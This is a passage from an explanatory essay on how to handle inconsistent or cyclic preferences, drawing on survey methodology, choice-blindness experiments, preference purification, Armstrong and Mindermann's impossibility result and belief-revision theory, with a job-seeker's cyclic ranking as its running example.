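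Sato and Tan report that the differences were not significant. But their test seems to have compared histogram bars instead of students, since its degrees of freedom add up to 109. The averages are therefore better evidence. Their new index, which uses information the consistency ratio discards, did rise steadily, from 0.20 among students who strongly agreed to 0.58 among those who strongly disagreed. Some kinds of inconsistency may therefore produce results that people don't recognise as theirs, even if the consistency ratio doesn't detect them.

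### Deleting people who fail a test

Health researchers often deal with odd answers more bluntly, by excluding the people who gave them. They rely heavily on discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments or services described by a few features, such as cost and risk. Some surveys repeat a question to see whether the answer changes. Others include a dominance test, in which one option is at least as good as the other on every listed feature and better on at least one.

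Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, ask whether deleting such responses investigates preferences or imposes them. They worry that deletion may remove valid preferences, bias the sample and leave too little data for reliable estimates, though they don't claim that every answer is rational. The statistical models behind these surveys already treat choices as partly random, so they may be able to accommodate some odd answers.

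Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, asked people to think aloud while they answered such a survey. The standard tests classed some people as irrational even though their spoken reasoning made sense. Some chose an apparently worse option because they assumed things the description didn't state, such as that a more expensive medical test would be of higher quality. Others seemed to consider only one feature, which can be a way of saving effort, but they explained that this feature mattered a great deal to them.

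In these cases the person's answer conflicted with the researcher's assumption about what everyone wants. A cycle, by contrast, is a conflict among the person's own comparisons. Someone who fails a dominance test may have no conflict in their standpoint, and removing them from the data in the name of consistency applies an outside standard of value. Researchers seldom test for cycles. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* summarised consistency checks, but only three of its summaries included a test of transitivity, and none found a failure.

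Instead of removing respondents from the data, researchers can tell them what looks wrong with their answers. Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026), in *Guidance or Misdirection?*, analysed a survey of 626 people with heart failure that did this. A practice question offered a choice between no device and two implanted devices that had risks and no benefits. More than half (340 people) chose a device. A random half of them were told that the device would not improve their daily activities but carried a risk of death or complications, and could then choose again. Of those 170 people, 121 (71%) still chose a device.

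In six trial interviews before the survey, three people had also chosen a device, and all three said it was a mistake when the interviewer asked about it. Talking to someone may have helped them understand the question, or they may have found it awkward to defend a strange answer. It is equally unclear why some survey respondents stuck to their choice. Some may have skimmed the message. But the analysis also found that people favoured a device more than its listed features could explain, and someone who would rather try something than nothing has no reason to change their mind when told something they already knew.

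The message was meant to correct one answer, but it also affected answers to later questions, where devices did offer benefits. The predicted chance of refusing a device in those questions was 18.0% among people who had seen the message and 9.6% among those who hadn't. The choices of people who had seen it also became about a quarter less consistent.

### What researchers do now

Researchers differ on whether to exclude people who fail dominance tests. Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, reviewed 112 surveys published in 2015. They found dominance tests in 28, and in 46% of those, researchers excluded people because of the test. Some failures are expected if choices are partly random. Among the choice sets that Tervonen and colleagues could check, fewer people failed than the model predicted in seven, and more failed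 in only two.

The decision whether to exclude respondents can affect many people. A survey about walking programmes, *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults*, excluded 19.8% of its sample for failing a dominance test. *Vaccine decision making in New Zealand* excluded people who changed their answer to either of two repeated questions. It also excluded those who repeatedly clicked "They are equal", although some of them may have had no preference to report. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* kept everyone, even though 23% failed a repeated question, partly because of the case against deletion.

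Of the studies that Tervonen and colleagues reviewed, ten checked whether excluding people changed the results, and none found that it did. This is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know what patients prefer on average, but it doesn't help an excluded patient whose view differs from the average.

More recently, researchers have been wary of treating the tests as pass or fail. In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas call them unreliable for screening people and recommend a measure of how well a statistical model fits each person's choices. *A reporting checklist for discrete choice experiments in health*, by Ride, Goranitis and colleagues, asks researchers to report whom they removed and why, but takes no position on whether they should remove anyone. In *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*,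 Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,279 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that researchers too often leave out details of their validity tests.

Excluding inconsistent people from the data can also make an effect appear where there is none. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a long line of experiments in which people rated some objects, chose between two they had rated about equally, and rated them all again. In the second ratings, the chosen object usually moved further ahead of the other, which psychologists took as proof that choosing something makes people like it more.

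But the researchers had removed everyone who chose the object they had rated lower, 21% of participants in the original 1956 experiment. Ratings are noisy, and a choice gives extra information about what a person prefers. Removing these people left a group who, on average, liked their chosen object more than their first rating suggested. Their second ratings would tend to show a bigger gap between the two objects even if nobody's preferences had changed.

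### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson and colleagues tested the same idea in a way that avoids this problem. In their 2005 experiment, they showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Most of the time people didn't notice, and explained why they had picked a face they had just turned down. Some said they liked the earrings, though the face they had originally chosen had none. The researchers call this choice blindness.

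They found the same thing at a supermarket stall, where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked a favourite and were then asked to try it again. The researchers used jars with a hidden compartment to switch the contents. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and fewer than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

Accepting the wrong option also changed what people chose later. When they saw the same pairs of faces again, they repeated their original choice 93% of the time if the faces had not been swapped, but only 56% of the time if they had. Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness "robust, replicable", and this experiment reproduced the original effect with new faces. However, they also discovered the effect, so their assessment is not independent.

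A repaired ranking could take hold in the same way. Suppose an adviser tells the job-seeker, "Your answers show that you rank the jobs A, B, C." The job-seeker may agree, explain why A comes first and give the same ranking a month later. The repair itself could have produced the endorsement, the reasons and the stable preference. However, people may notice more when choosing a job than when choosing jam, because they care more about the outcome.

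Consistency supports a ranking less than it seems to. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in 2003 that thinking about the digits of their social security number affected how much people would pay for goods such as wine. The researchers argue that people then use their first valuation as a guide to later ones, so an arbitrary start can lead to orderly prices. They call this coherent arbitrariness.

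Johansson and colleagues describe similar results for pain. People consistently paid more to avoid a worse pain than a milder one, but someone might pay 20p to avoid a particular pain in one part of an experiment and 40p to avoid the same pain a few minutes later. Within each part, their answers would pass any test of transitivity. They knew which pain was worse, but seemed to have no settled idea of how much to pay to avoid it.

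Johansson and colleagues point out that arbitrary influences might fade if people started with preferences that were important to them. But an algorithm that receives only a consistent set of prices can't distinguish prices that began with something the person values from prices that began with a number the person happened to be thinking about.

### Why a refusal counts for more

If people often accept results that aren't theirs, their acceptance is weak evidence. Suppose people accept 95% of the rankings that match their commitments and two-thirds of those that don't, which is roughly how often the shoppers missed a switch. If a ranking starts with a 50% chance of matching, acceptance raises that chance to only 59%, and refusal lowers it to 13%.

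The 95% is a guess, but whatever the true figure, a refusal is stronger evidence than an acceptance as long as people accept wrong rankings more than half the time and right ones more often still. How much stronger depends on the figure. If people accept only 75% of the rankings that match their commitments, a refusal lowers the chance that the ranking matches from 50% to just 43%.

That second case may be common, because people can have commitments they don't recognise, as in Sankaran's H2O example. A refusal is therefore most informative when the person understands what the ranking implies. Their reasons can help, but it matters when they give them. Ryan and colleagues heard people reason while they were choosing, whereas Johansson and colleagues asked for reasons afterwards and found few differences between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones.

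Researchers could make acceptance more informative by adding a decoy, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with their absurd axioms. They could show each person the repaired ranking alongside one that reverses a comparison at random, or one made from somebody else's answers. If people accepted the decoy just as readily, their approval of the repair would be very weak evidence that the ranking is theirs. Similarly, most participants in Klingefjord and colleagues' study felt well represented by their values cards, but this is stronger evidence if they would have rejected a stranger's card.

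A refusal doesn't show which ranking would be right, though. If the job-seeker understands the ranking A, B, C and rejects it, five other rankings remain, and the job-seeker may reject those as well.

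## Is there a consistent set of preferences there to be recovered?

A job-seeker who rejects all six possible rankings of three jobs may have a ranking but fail to recognise it, or may not have one. Economists have debated the second possibility in relation to preference purification, the attempt to infer what a person would prefer if they made no errors of reasoning.

Economists usually judge how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer. This is difficult when preferences depend on details that shouldn't matter. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and said whether they would sell it for the same sums. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Having just received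 a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

Purification is supposed to answer such questions. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging", want to steer people towards what they would choose if they had perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. This assumes that people's preferences would then be consistent.

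### Joe and SuperReasoner

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists assume that people have a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences, though they don't believe that this "inner rational agent" literally exists. Infante and colleagues find no evidence in psychology for such a capacity.

Their main example is Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit at a cafeteria and takes whichever is more prominent on the counter. To find out which he really prefers, we are supposed to ask what he would choose without his limitations. So they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information.

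SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Those facts may not settle how to weigh enjoyment against health. If they don't, he still feels Joe's inclination to take whichever is in front, and he can follow it without making an error in reasoning.

If a fully rational person must have a settled preference between any two options, SuperReasoner would have to invent one where Joe has none, perhaps arbitrarily. We might have no way of knowing which preference he would invent, and it would hardly count as one that Joe already had.

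Infante and colleagues also argue that hidden preferences explain nothing. Prominent food attracts Joe's attention, and he gives more weight to the qualities he is attending to. This explains why he chooses cake one day and fruit another, and calling either choice an error adds nothing. Some economists look for the rational agent in "System 2", the slow, reflective side of the mind. We can't assume that System 2 could produce consistent preferences by itself, because it evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1 and seems mainly to support it.

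They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as buying electricity from a more expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing. We can safely assume that the buyer would rather pay less for the same electricity.

The Allais gambles are less clear. When Savage corrected his own choices, he reduced both choices to the question of whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he kept his choice of gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. Infante and colleagues point out that his answer was simply a third preference, which he trusted more than the other two. Someone who felt surest about gamble 4 could have reasoned in the opposite direction and given up gamble 1 instead.

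Even if people have no hidden consistent preferences, a repair algorithm can still make data fit a model, which Infante and colleagues call regularisation. They compare this to an economist whose model gives every worker one home. Some workers have two homes and some have none, so the economist has to classify them somehow, but wouldn't claim to have discovered where they really live.

A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient might need to regularise the patient's conflicting survey answers, perhaps with the correction for misjudged probabilities that Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed. The regularised preferences may be the best guide available, and Infante and colleagues object only to describing the correction as the removal of errors. It treats the patient as having false beliefs about the probabilities, but the survey stated them, and a patient who had just read "1%"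 would say 1% if asked. Infante and colleagues also quote Bleichrodt and colleagues as admitting that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial.

### Does Joe's regret reveal what he prefers?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a purified preference without imagining an inner agent. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses his example of Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets, and that he would therefore choose fruit if he were rational. The evidence comes from Joe's other attitudes, and Joe can dispute the conclusion.

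In their rejoinder, Infante and colleagues add that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity as well as for sticking to resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he were hungry in the cafeteria and had brought too little money for the cake, he might regret having to eat the fruit. If we asked him which situation brings out his true self, his answer might depend on where we asked.

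Hausman also suggests finding out what people prefer through experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that we often can't tell which method is unbiased. People may choose one option over another and yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. Choosing and pricing both seem to be unbiased ways to measure preferences, but in such cases they give opposite results.

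The strength of Hausman's argument depends on the pattern of Joe's regrets. If he regretted the binges in almost every situation, even when he was next hungry, and never regretted missing a cake, his attitudes would strongly support choosing the fruit. If he regretted them only in front of the mirror, they would support it much less. Street gives priority to deeply held judgements, which would also favour health because so many of Joe's other plans depend on it. But someone can care more about health than about cake and still eat cake occasionally without being inconsistent.

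### Coherence without an inner agent

A defender of purification can also appeal to structural rationality instead of to how a person would reason. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's attitudes, whatever their content and however they were formed. Joe's purified preferences are then the ones he would have if his attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. This definition doesn't depend on how he would become coherent, whether through careful thought, a friend's advice or luck, so it doesn't require an inner agent.

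This is a good description of what many repair algorithms try to compute. But the requirements of structural rationality usually leave open which attitude should change. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that he must choose the fruit to do so, and intends to choose the cake. We could state the requirement he breaks in two ways:

- **Narrow:** If Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that he must choose the fruit to do so, then rationality requires him to intend to choose the fruit.
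- **Wide:** Rationality requires that, if Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that he must choose the fruit to do so, he intends to choose the fruit.

The narrow version requires Joe to choose the fruit. The wide version, which the philosopher John Broome defends, only forbids the combination. Joe can satisfy it by choosing the fruit, by giving up his aim of staying healthy, or by changing his mind about whether he needs the fruit. His evidence may rule out the third option, but the wide version doesn't favour either of the first two.

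The narrow version implies that someone who intends to rob a bank and believes they need a mask is rationally required to intend to get one. The wide version also lets them meet the requirement by giving up the robbery, which is a good reason to prefer it. Read the same way, transitivity forbids the job-seeker's cycle without specifying which comparison the job-seeker should revise.

Defenders of this approach accept that several coherent versions of a person may be equally close to the real one. They reply that if Joe stopped caring about his health, that might conflict with many of his other attitudes, so the closest coherent version of him would often choose the fruit. They add that common knowledge about what is good for people can break any remaining tie. Health usually makes a life go better, which favours the fruit, although this would not override a coherent preference for cake.

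The second answer may satisfy a doctor or a policymaker, who aims to benefit Joe. Someone who wants to correct Joe only by his own standards can't use it, because the tie-breaker is an outside standard of value. It also wouldn't help the job-seeker much, since being near one's parents, earning more and having free evenings are all usually good for people.

A second difficulty is that Joe doesn't have the purified preferences, so it is unclear why anyone should satisfy them. Defenders can borrow Hausman's view that preferences are evidence of what is good for a person but don't make it good. On that view, the preferences of a coherent Joe might be useful evidence about what is good for the actual Joe. This defense again suits a policymaker better than a constructivist, for whom Joe's reasons come from his own standpoint.

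Closeness also needs a more precise definition. Someone who believes a job pays more than £40,000 also believes it pays more than £39,000, and so on, so correcting one belief could count as one change or as thousands. Defenders can count the corrections they make instead of the beliefs affected, but they must still decide whether a passing wish counts as much as a lifelong aim. They also have to hope that making Joe's attitudes to food coherent won't create conflicts elsewhere, because nobody can check all his attitudes at once.

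### Several acceptable ways to weigh the same things

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that purification faces a dilemma. If purified preferences are already in people's minds, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement. That is implausible for people who make Allais's choices, since they don't seem weak-willed. If purified preferences are only what people would want in better circumstances, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but reading can still be worthwhile for the rest of us.

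Thoma's solution starts from people's desires about the features of their options, such as taste, health and cost. People form an overall preference by weighing those features, often only when they have to choose. Their desires may be too vague to fix exact weights. Several ways of weighing the features are then acceptable, so inconsistent choices can each be reasonable.

The job-seeker's cycle could arise like this. Suppose they would score four jobs as follows:

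| Job | Near parents | Pay | Free evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the job-seeker, A beats B if being near their parents outweighs pay, B beats C if pay outweighs free evenings, and C beats A if free evenings outweigh being near their parents. Each comparison fits some set of weights, but no single set fits all three. D comes last whatever the weights. If the job-seeker's desires allow any of the three features to matter most, D's last place follows from those desires, but an algorithm can rank A, B and C only by choosing weights for the job-seeker.

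Thoma therefore defends Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which leaves two options unranked if the person sometimes chooses each over the other. On her reading, the rule should ignore a choice only when the person misunderstood the options and would otherwise have chosen differently, as with Beth and the peanuts. Some philosophers would object that a rational person should settle on one set of weights, because someone with cyclic preferences might pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Thoma replies that if the person would have to pick the weights arbitrarily, the resulting ranking doesn't show what was in their interests before they picked.

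Anyone who infers what is good for Joe from his choices must also decide how far to trust them. Three principles seem attractive:

- **Individualism:** An option can be better for Joe only if he would choose it in some situation, and it is better if he would choose it in every situation.
- **Context-independence:** What is better for Joe doesn't depend on irrelevant details such as the display.
- **Sovereignty:** Whatever Joe chooses in a situation is better for him in that situation.

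If Joe always chose the fruit, the three principles would agree. But his choice depends on the display, so sovereignty implies that what is better for him also depends on the display, which contradicts context-independence. Individualism doesn't determine which food is better for him, because he chooses cake in some situations and fruit in others. Purification gives up sovereignty. Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids the conflict by leaving cake and fruit unranked. Sugden's own proposal, as Thoma describes it, is to stop ranking the foods and ask only whether people have more options.

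Under a weaker version of sovereignty, called consumer autonomy, a choice is trustworthy only if the person knows what influenced it. If Joe doesn't know that the display affects him, an adviser should tell him that it does instead of guessing what he would choose without the display. Knowledge may not be enough, though, since a drug user can know exactly what triggers a craving and still wish to be free of it.

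### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone would never reveal which of Joe's choices were mistakes. They model a person as a reward function R, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

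Joe's habit of taking whatever is in front has at least five explanations:

| What Joe prefers | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Whatever is in front | He takes what he prefers |
| Whatever is at the back | He always takes what he likes least |
| Neither | He takes what is in front out of habit |
| Fruit | The display overrides his preference |
| Cake | The display overrides his preference |

All five predict the same choices, however many times Joe visits the cafeteria. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes that the observer can already predict everything the person will do, so more data would not help.

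The second explanation seems absurd, and scientists would normally reject it by preferring simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Replacing R with −R as well reverses the values twice, which gives the original behaviour:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A program for the opposite explanation therefore needs only a few more instructions than a program for the original. Some of the simplest explanations are useless for finding out what a person wants, such as the one on which Joe prefers nothing. A sensible account of human biases would be more complicated. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language to measure simplicity, because a contrived one could make any explanation look short.

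Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about preferences or planning that they cannot learn from behaviour. Apesteguia and Ballester make one when they assume that people choose the better of two options more often than the worse one. Hausman makes another when he trusts Joe's regret more than his choice of cake. Both assumptions may be reasonable, and people often agree about when someone is being irrational. We would still need such an assumption if we asked Joe what he wants, because his answer is also behaviour and we have to decide when to believe it.

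Economists have long known of a related problem. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour does not determine both preferences and beliefs without further restrictions. Reward models have a similar limitation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of options people have compared.

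Experiments can help once researchers have made some assumptions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who keeps choosing among options that succeed or fail. If the user mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that succeeds 60% of the time seems to succeed 80% of the time, and the user acts just like an unbiased person whose option really does succeed 80% of the time. If the user instead has confirmation bias, they discount failures more as their confidence grows. Given the paper's assumptions about how each kind of user learns, an observer can detect this bias by making a favourite option fail repeatedly, because a biased user would stick with the option when an unbiased one would give it up.

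Practical tests for mistakes can contradict one another. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three such tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They examined two common patterns in choices between gambles, avoiding risk even when little money is at stake and the common ratio effect. Someone shows the common ratio effect if, for example, they prefer $30 for sure to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30.

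| Test | What counts as a sign of a mistake | Verdict on the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person misunderstood the options | Not mistakes |
| Confidence | The person was unsure about the choice | Not showing the patterns is a mistake |
| Matching | The same pattern appears in similar tasks without risk, where it is clearly wrong | Mistakes |

None of the tests is conclusive. The first missed many clearly mistaken choices in the riskless tasks. Low confidence often meant that people weren't sure they would be lucky or found the options about equally good. The patterns in the riskless tasks became much weaker when people understood that there was no risk, so much of the matching came from confusion about the tasks.

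Bernheim and colleagues also doubt that anyone could prove that a person's values are mistaken. If someone understands the options and picks the best one by their own criteria, it is hard to see what evidence could show that they should have used different criteria. Joe may be in that position whenever he chooses between cake and fruit.

### Soup or salad

Humean constructivists look for what follows from a person's standpoint, but sometimes nothing useful does. They face this problem even though, unlike economists, they needn't suppose that the standpoint contains a hidden ranking. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges that they ought to have lunch and can choose either soup or salad. They judge that they ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that they ought to have the salad and not the soup. They know that they can't have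 both. This differs from ordinary indecision, in which a person considers each option without committing to either.

Street's rule that deeper judgements take priority doesn't help, because both judgements are equally shallow. On her theory, someone who knowingly contradicts themselves in this way hasn't really made either judgement, so neither can give them a reason to choose the soup or the salad. They have also made no separate judgement that the soup's taste or the salad's freshness counts in its favour. So they seem to have no reason to choose either, even though they ought to eat.

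A constructivist might reply that the person's reason to have lunch gives them some reason to choose each dish, because either would be enough for lunch. But if having a reason to achieve an end gave people some reason to do anything that would achieve it, a hungry person would have some reason to kill themselves, since that would also end the hunger. Most people firmly judge that they have no such reason, and Street's theory is supposed to respect their deepest judgements.

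The constructivist could add an exception for anything the person judges they have no reason to do. To be consistent, they would need the same exception for necessary means. Street's traveller might not realise that only a plane will get her to Rome in time, and so judge that she has no reason to board one. Under the exception, that judgement would cancel her reason to get to Rome, although the theory was meant to stop this kind of ignorance from cancelling reasons.

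Another option is to accept the result, as Street does with the coherent Caligula. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* objects that the person at lunch, unlike Caligula, is confused, and that telling them they have no reason to order either dish wouldn't help.

It still follows that the person has a reason to have the soup or the salad, since they ought to have lunch and having one or the other is necessary for that. But this reason doesn't favour either dish. Critics of Street may think there is some reason to choose each, because both are tasty and filling, but if those reasons are equally strong, they don't favour one dish over the other.

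An algorithm that must return a strict ranking will still put one dish first. If it minimises reversals, it finds a tie and has to break it, perhaps at random or by menu order. Asking how strongly the person holds each judgement wouldn't help, because the strengths are equal.

The job-seeker's cycle is slightly different because no two of its comparisons contradict each other. All three can therefore be real judgements, and one may be more deeply held than the others. But if the job-seeker accepts transitivity and holds all three comparisons equally lightly, they are in much the same position as the person at lunch. Their standpoint may give them a reason to take one of the jobs without making any particular job the right one.

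## Can the choice of what to revise be left to the person?

Most people's standpoints contain much more than three lightly held comparisons. The job-seeker probably has reasons for each comparison, plans that depend on some of them, and opinions about which of their preferences to trust. A designer who doesn't want to decide which comparison to revise can look for a repair rule in those reasons, plans and opinions, or show the job-seeker the possible repairs and let them pick. A more cautious designer can leave the conflict unresolved and act only on conclusions that every repair supports.

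### What would the person give up last?

Logicians have studied the choice of what to give up since the 1980s, mostly for beliefs. Their main theory, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, removing a belief takes three steps:

1. Find every largest part of the person's beliefs that doesn't imply the unwanted belief. Logicians call these parts remainders.
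2. Select the best remainders.
3. Keep only the beliefs that all the selected remainders share.

The same steps can remove a contradiction. If transitivity counts as part of the logic, the job-seeker's cycle has three remainders, each with two comparisons. Selecting one remainder produces a full ranking. Selecting the two that contain A ≻ B leaves only that comparison, because they share no other, so C is unranked. Selecting all three leaves no comparisons.

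Gärdenfors proposed giving up the least entrenched beliefs first. For him, a belief is more entrenched if it is more useful in inquiry and deliberation, so a law of nature usually outranks a single observation. For values, the nearest equivalent is how many of a person's other attitudes support a judgement or depend on it.

In his theory, entrenchment has to be transitive, and his postulates imply that for any two beliefs, one is at least as entrenched as the other. Someone who can't rank three jobs would therefore need a complete ranking of their beliefs by how willing they are to give each one up. If that ranking had gaps or cycles, it would have to be repaired too.

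The ordering may not be the person's own. *Belief Revision* notes that such orderings could be a matter of logic or reflect personal preferences. They could also come from a program. In an example from *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2022), a streaming service has recorded that a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy. The user then says that the comedy is better than the arthouse film. The service could put the comedy first, followed by the arthouse film and then the biopic, or it could put the biopic first, followed by the comedy and then the arthouse film.

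Each list keeps one of the two original comparisons. If the service chooses the first list, it acts as though the user cared more about the arthouse film beating the biopic than about the biopic beating the comedy. Haret and Wallner prove that a service whose choices satisfy certain rules always acts as though it had such a ranking of comparisons. But the service might have chosen that list only because its programmer set it to break ties alphabetically.

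The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adapted belief revision to preferences in *Changes in preference* (1995) and later work. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) illustrates his model with a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then tries the Afghan and Chinese menus again and comes to prefer the Chinese. The model keeps the new preference and changes as few of the others as possible. It also allows for preferences that should change last. If the diner's preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese is one of these, their new ranking is Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan.

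The diner could supply that list of protected preferences, but the rule that the newest preference always stays is part of the model. The rule makes sense for someone who has just learned something from a meal. The job-seeker has learned nothing between one question and the next, so the rule would protect whichever comparison the adviser happened to ask about last. Some versions of belief revision avoid this by allowing older beliefs that have more value to override a new one.

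Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing as little as possible. Changing preferences takes effort, old preferences can preserve the results of reasoning that the person has forgotten, and stable preferences support a person's identity and long-term plans. The second and third reasons also support protecting well-connected preferences, but counting changed comparisons ignores how well connected each is.

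### Measuring depth by support

Street's depth condition does take connections into account. An adviser could try to measure them by asking why the job-seeker holds each comparison and what else they would have to reconsider if they gave it up. The answers might look like this, next to the strengths they gave earlier:

| Comparison | Strength | Other judgements that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B | 6 | Saving for their parents' care, spending holidays with them |
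| B ≻ C | 3 | None |
| C ≻ A | 2 | Living near their children's school, leaving weekday visits to a sister, a promise to their partner, coaching a local team |

The job-seeker prefers C to A because they think evenings with their partner and children should come before living near their parents, and they have arranged much of their life around that. They prefer B to C only because more money seems better, and they have no plans for the money. B over C is therefore the least entrenched comparison, and reversing it gives the ranking C, A, B. If they had instead given up the preference they felt least strongly, they would have dropped C over A and taken job A.

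Strength and support can differ so much because people feel more strongly about whatever has their attention. If the job-seeker's father had a fall last month, living near him will seem urgent. The job-seeker may feel little about their family evenings because they settled that question years ago and nobody has challenged it since. Beth's wish for chili may likewise be more vivid at lunchtime than her wish to live to 80.

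However, the measurement depends on how the adviser words the job-seeker's commitment. Under AGM's dominance rule, if one belief implies another, the second must be at least as entrenched as the first, because nobody can drop the second and still hold the first. The principle "family evenings come before living near my parents" implies C over A, so that ranking is at least as entrenched as the principle. If the adviser instead writes "Family evenings matter a great deal to me", which doesn't imply C over A, the job-seeker could keep that commitment, rank A above C, and leave much of the network as it was.

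The adviser also has to find out which judgements rest on which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. They started with the same two beliefs about the party and Ms Smith, so a list of those beliefs would not have predicted the difference.

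Only the person can supply these links, but they may get them wrong. The shoppers and students gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, and a job-seeker whose adviser asks "why?" may give a reason they have just thought of.

Counting dependent judgements is also a problem because the job-seeker could describe their evenings as one commitment or as five, one for each weekday. Street's idea of depth includes strength as well as support, so somebody has to decide how to combine them. Suppose each dependent judgement adds a fixed number of points to a comparison's strength. The preference for C over A, which has four dependents, becomes stronger than the preference for B over C once each dependent is worth more than a quarter of a point, and the job-seeker should then take job C instead of job A.

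### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker can want a cigarette and wish they didn't. Haret and Wallner credit the economist Amartya Sen with the idea that these higher-order preferences should settle conflicts among ordinary ones.

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that preferences can't be distinguished from mistakes by behaviour alone, has developed a method based on higher-order preferences. It starts with "partial preferences", simple comparisons recorded with the mental model the person used when making them. As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains, the method sorts these by level, separating preferences about the world from preferences about preferences. It then combines them from the top level down, updating its own procedure after each level. The result is a utility function, which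 scores every possible history of the world. Armstrong describes this function as synthesised rather than learned because he doesn't think it exists in the person beforehand.

Armstrong also argues that people want to keep some of their apparent inconsistencies. Someone who always prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time travelling between them. But someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose makes the same trips for good reasons. Armstrong's favourite film depends on his mood. He would like more control over his moods and might get rid of the worst ones, but he wouldn't want to stop having moods.

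Observers can interpret the same desire in several ways. Suppose someone wants a certain amount of company each week, so they seek people out on some days and avoid them on others. We could call the variation an error and decide that they either like company or don't. We could accept it as a real preference about weekly averages. Or we could treat company as a means to something else, such as feeling connected to people. Armstrong warns against relying too much on any of these interpretations. If we treat everything as an error, the person ends up with no preferences. If we accept everything, each passing mood becomes a value. If we treat everything as a means, the person is left with only a few simple aims. He concludes that we can't call someone inconsistent until we know which of their preferences they endorse.

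This improves on methods that treat every cycle as a fault. The job-seeker may be happy to care about different things in different comparisons, as Tversky's student was. But they can take only one job, so they still need a way to choose.

A higher-order preference might give the person a reason to give up one comparison rather than another. If the job-seeker doesn't want money to decide anything that affects their family, they should give up B over C, which leaves the ranking C, A, B. But suppose they also want to stop talking themselves out of their strongest feelings. This conflicts with the first higher-order preference, because it means giving up C over A, the comparison they feel least strongly about, which leaves the ranking A, B, C.

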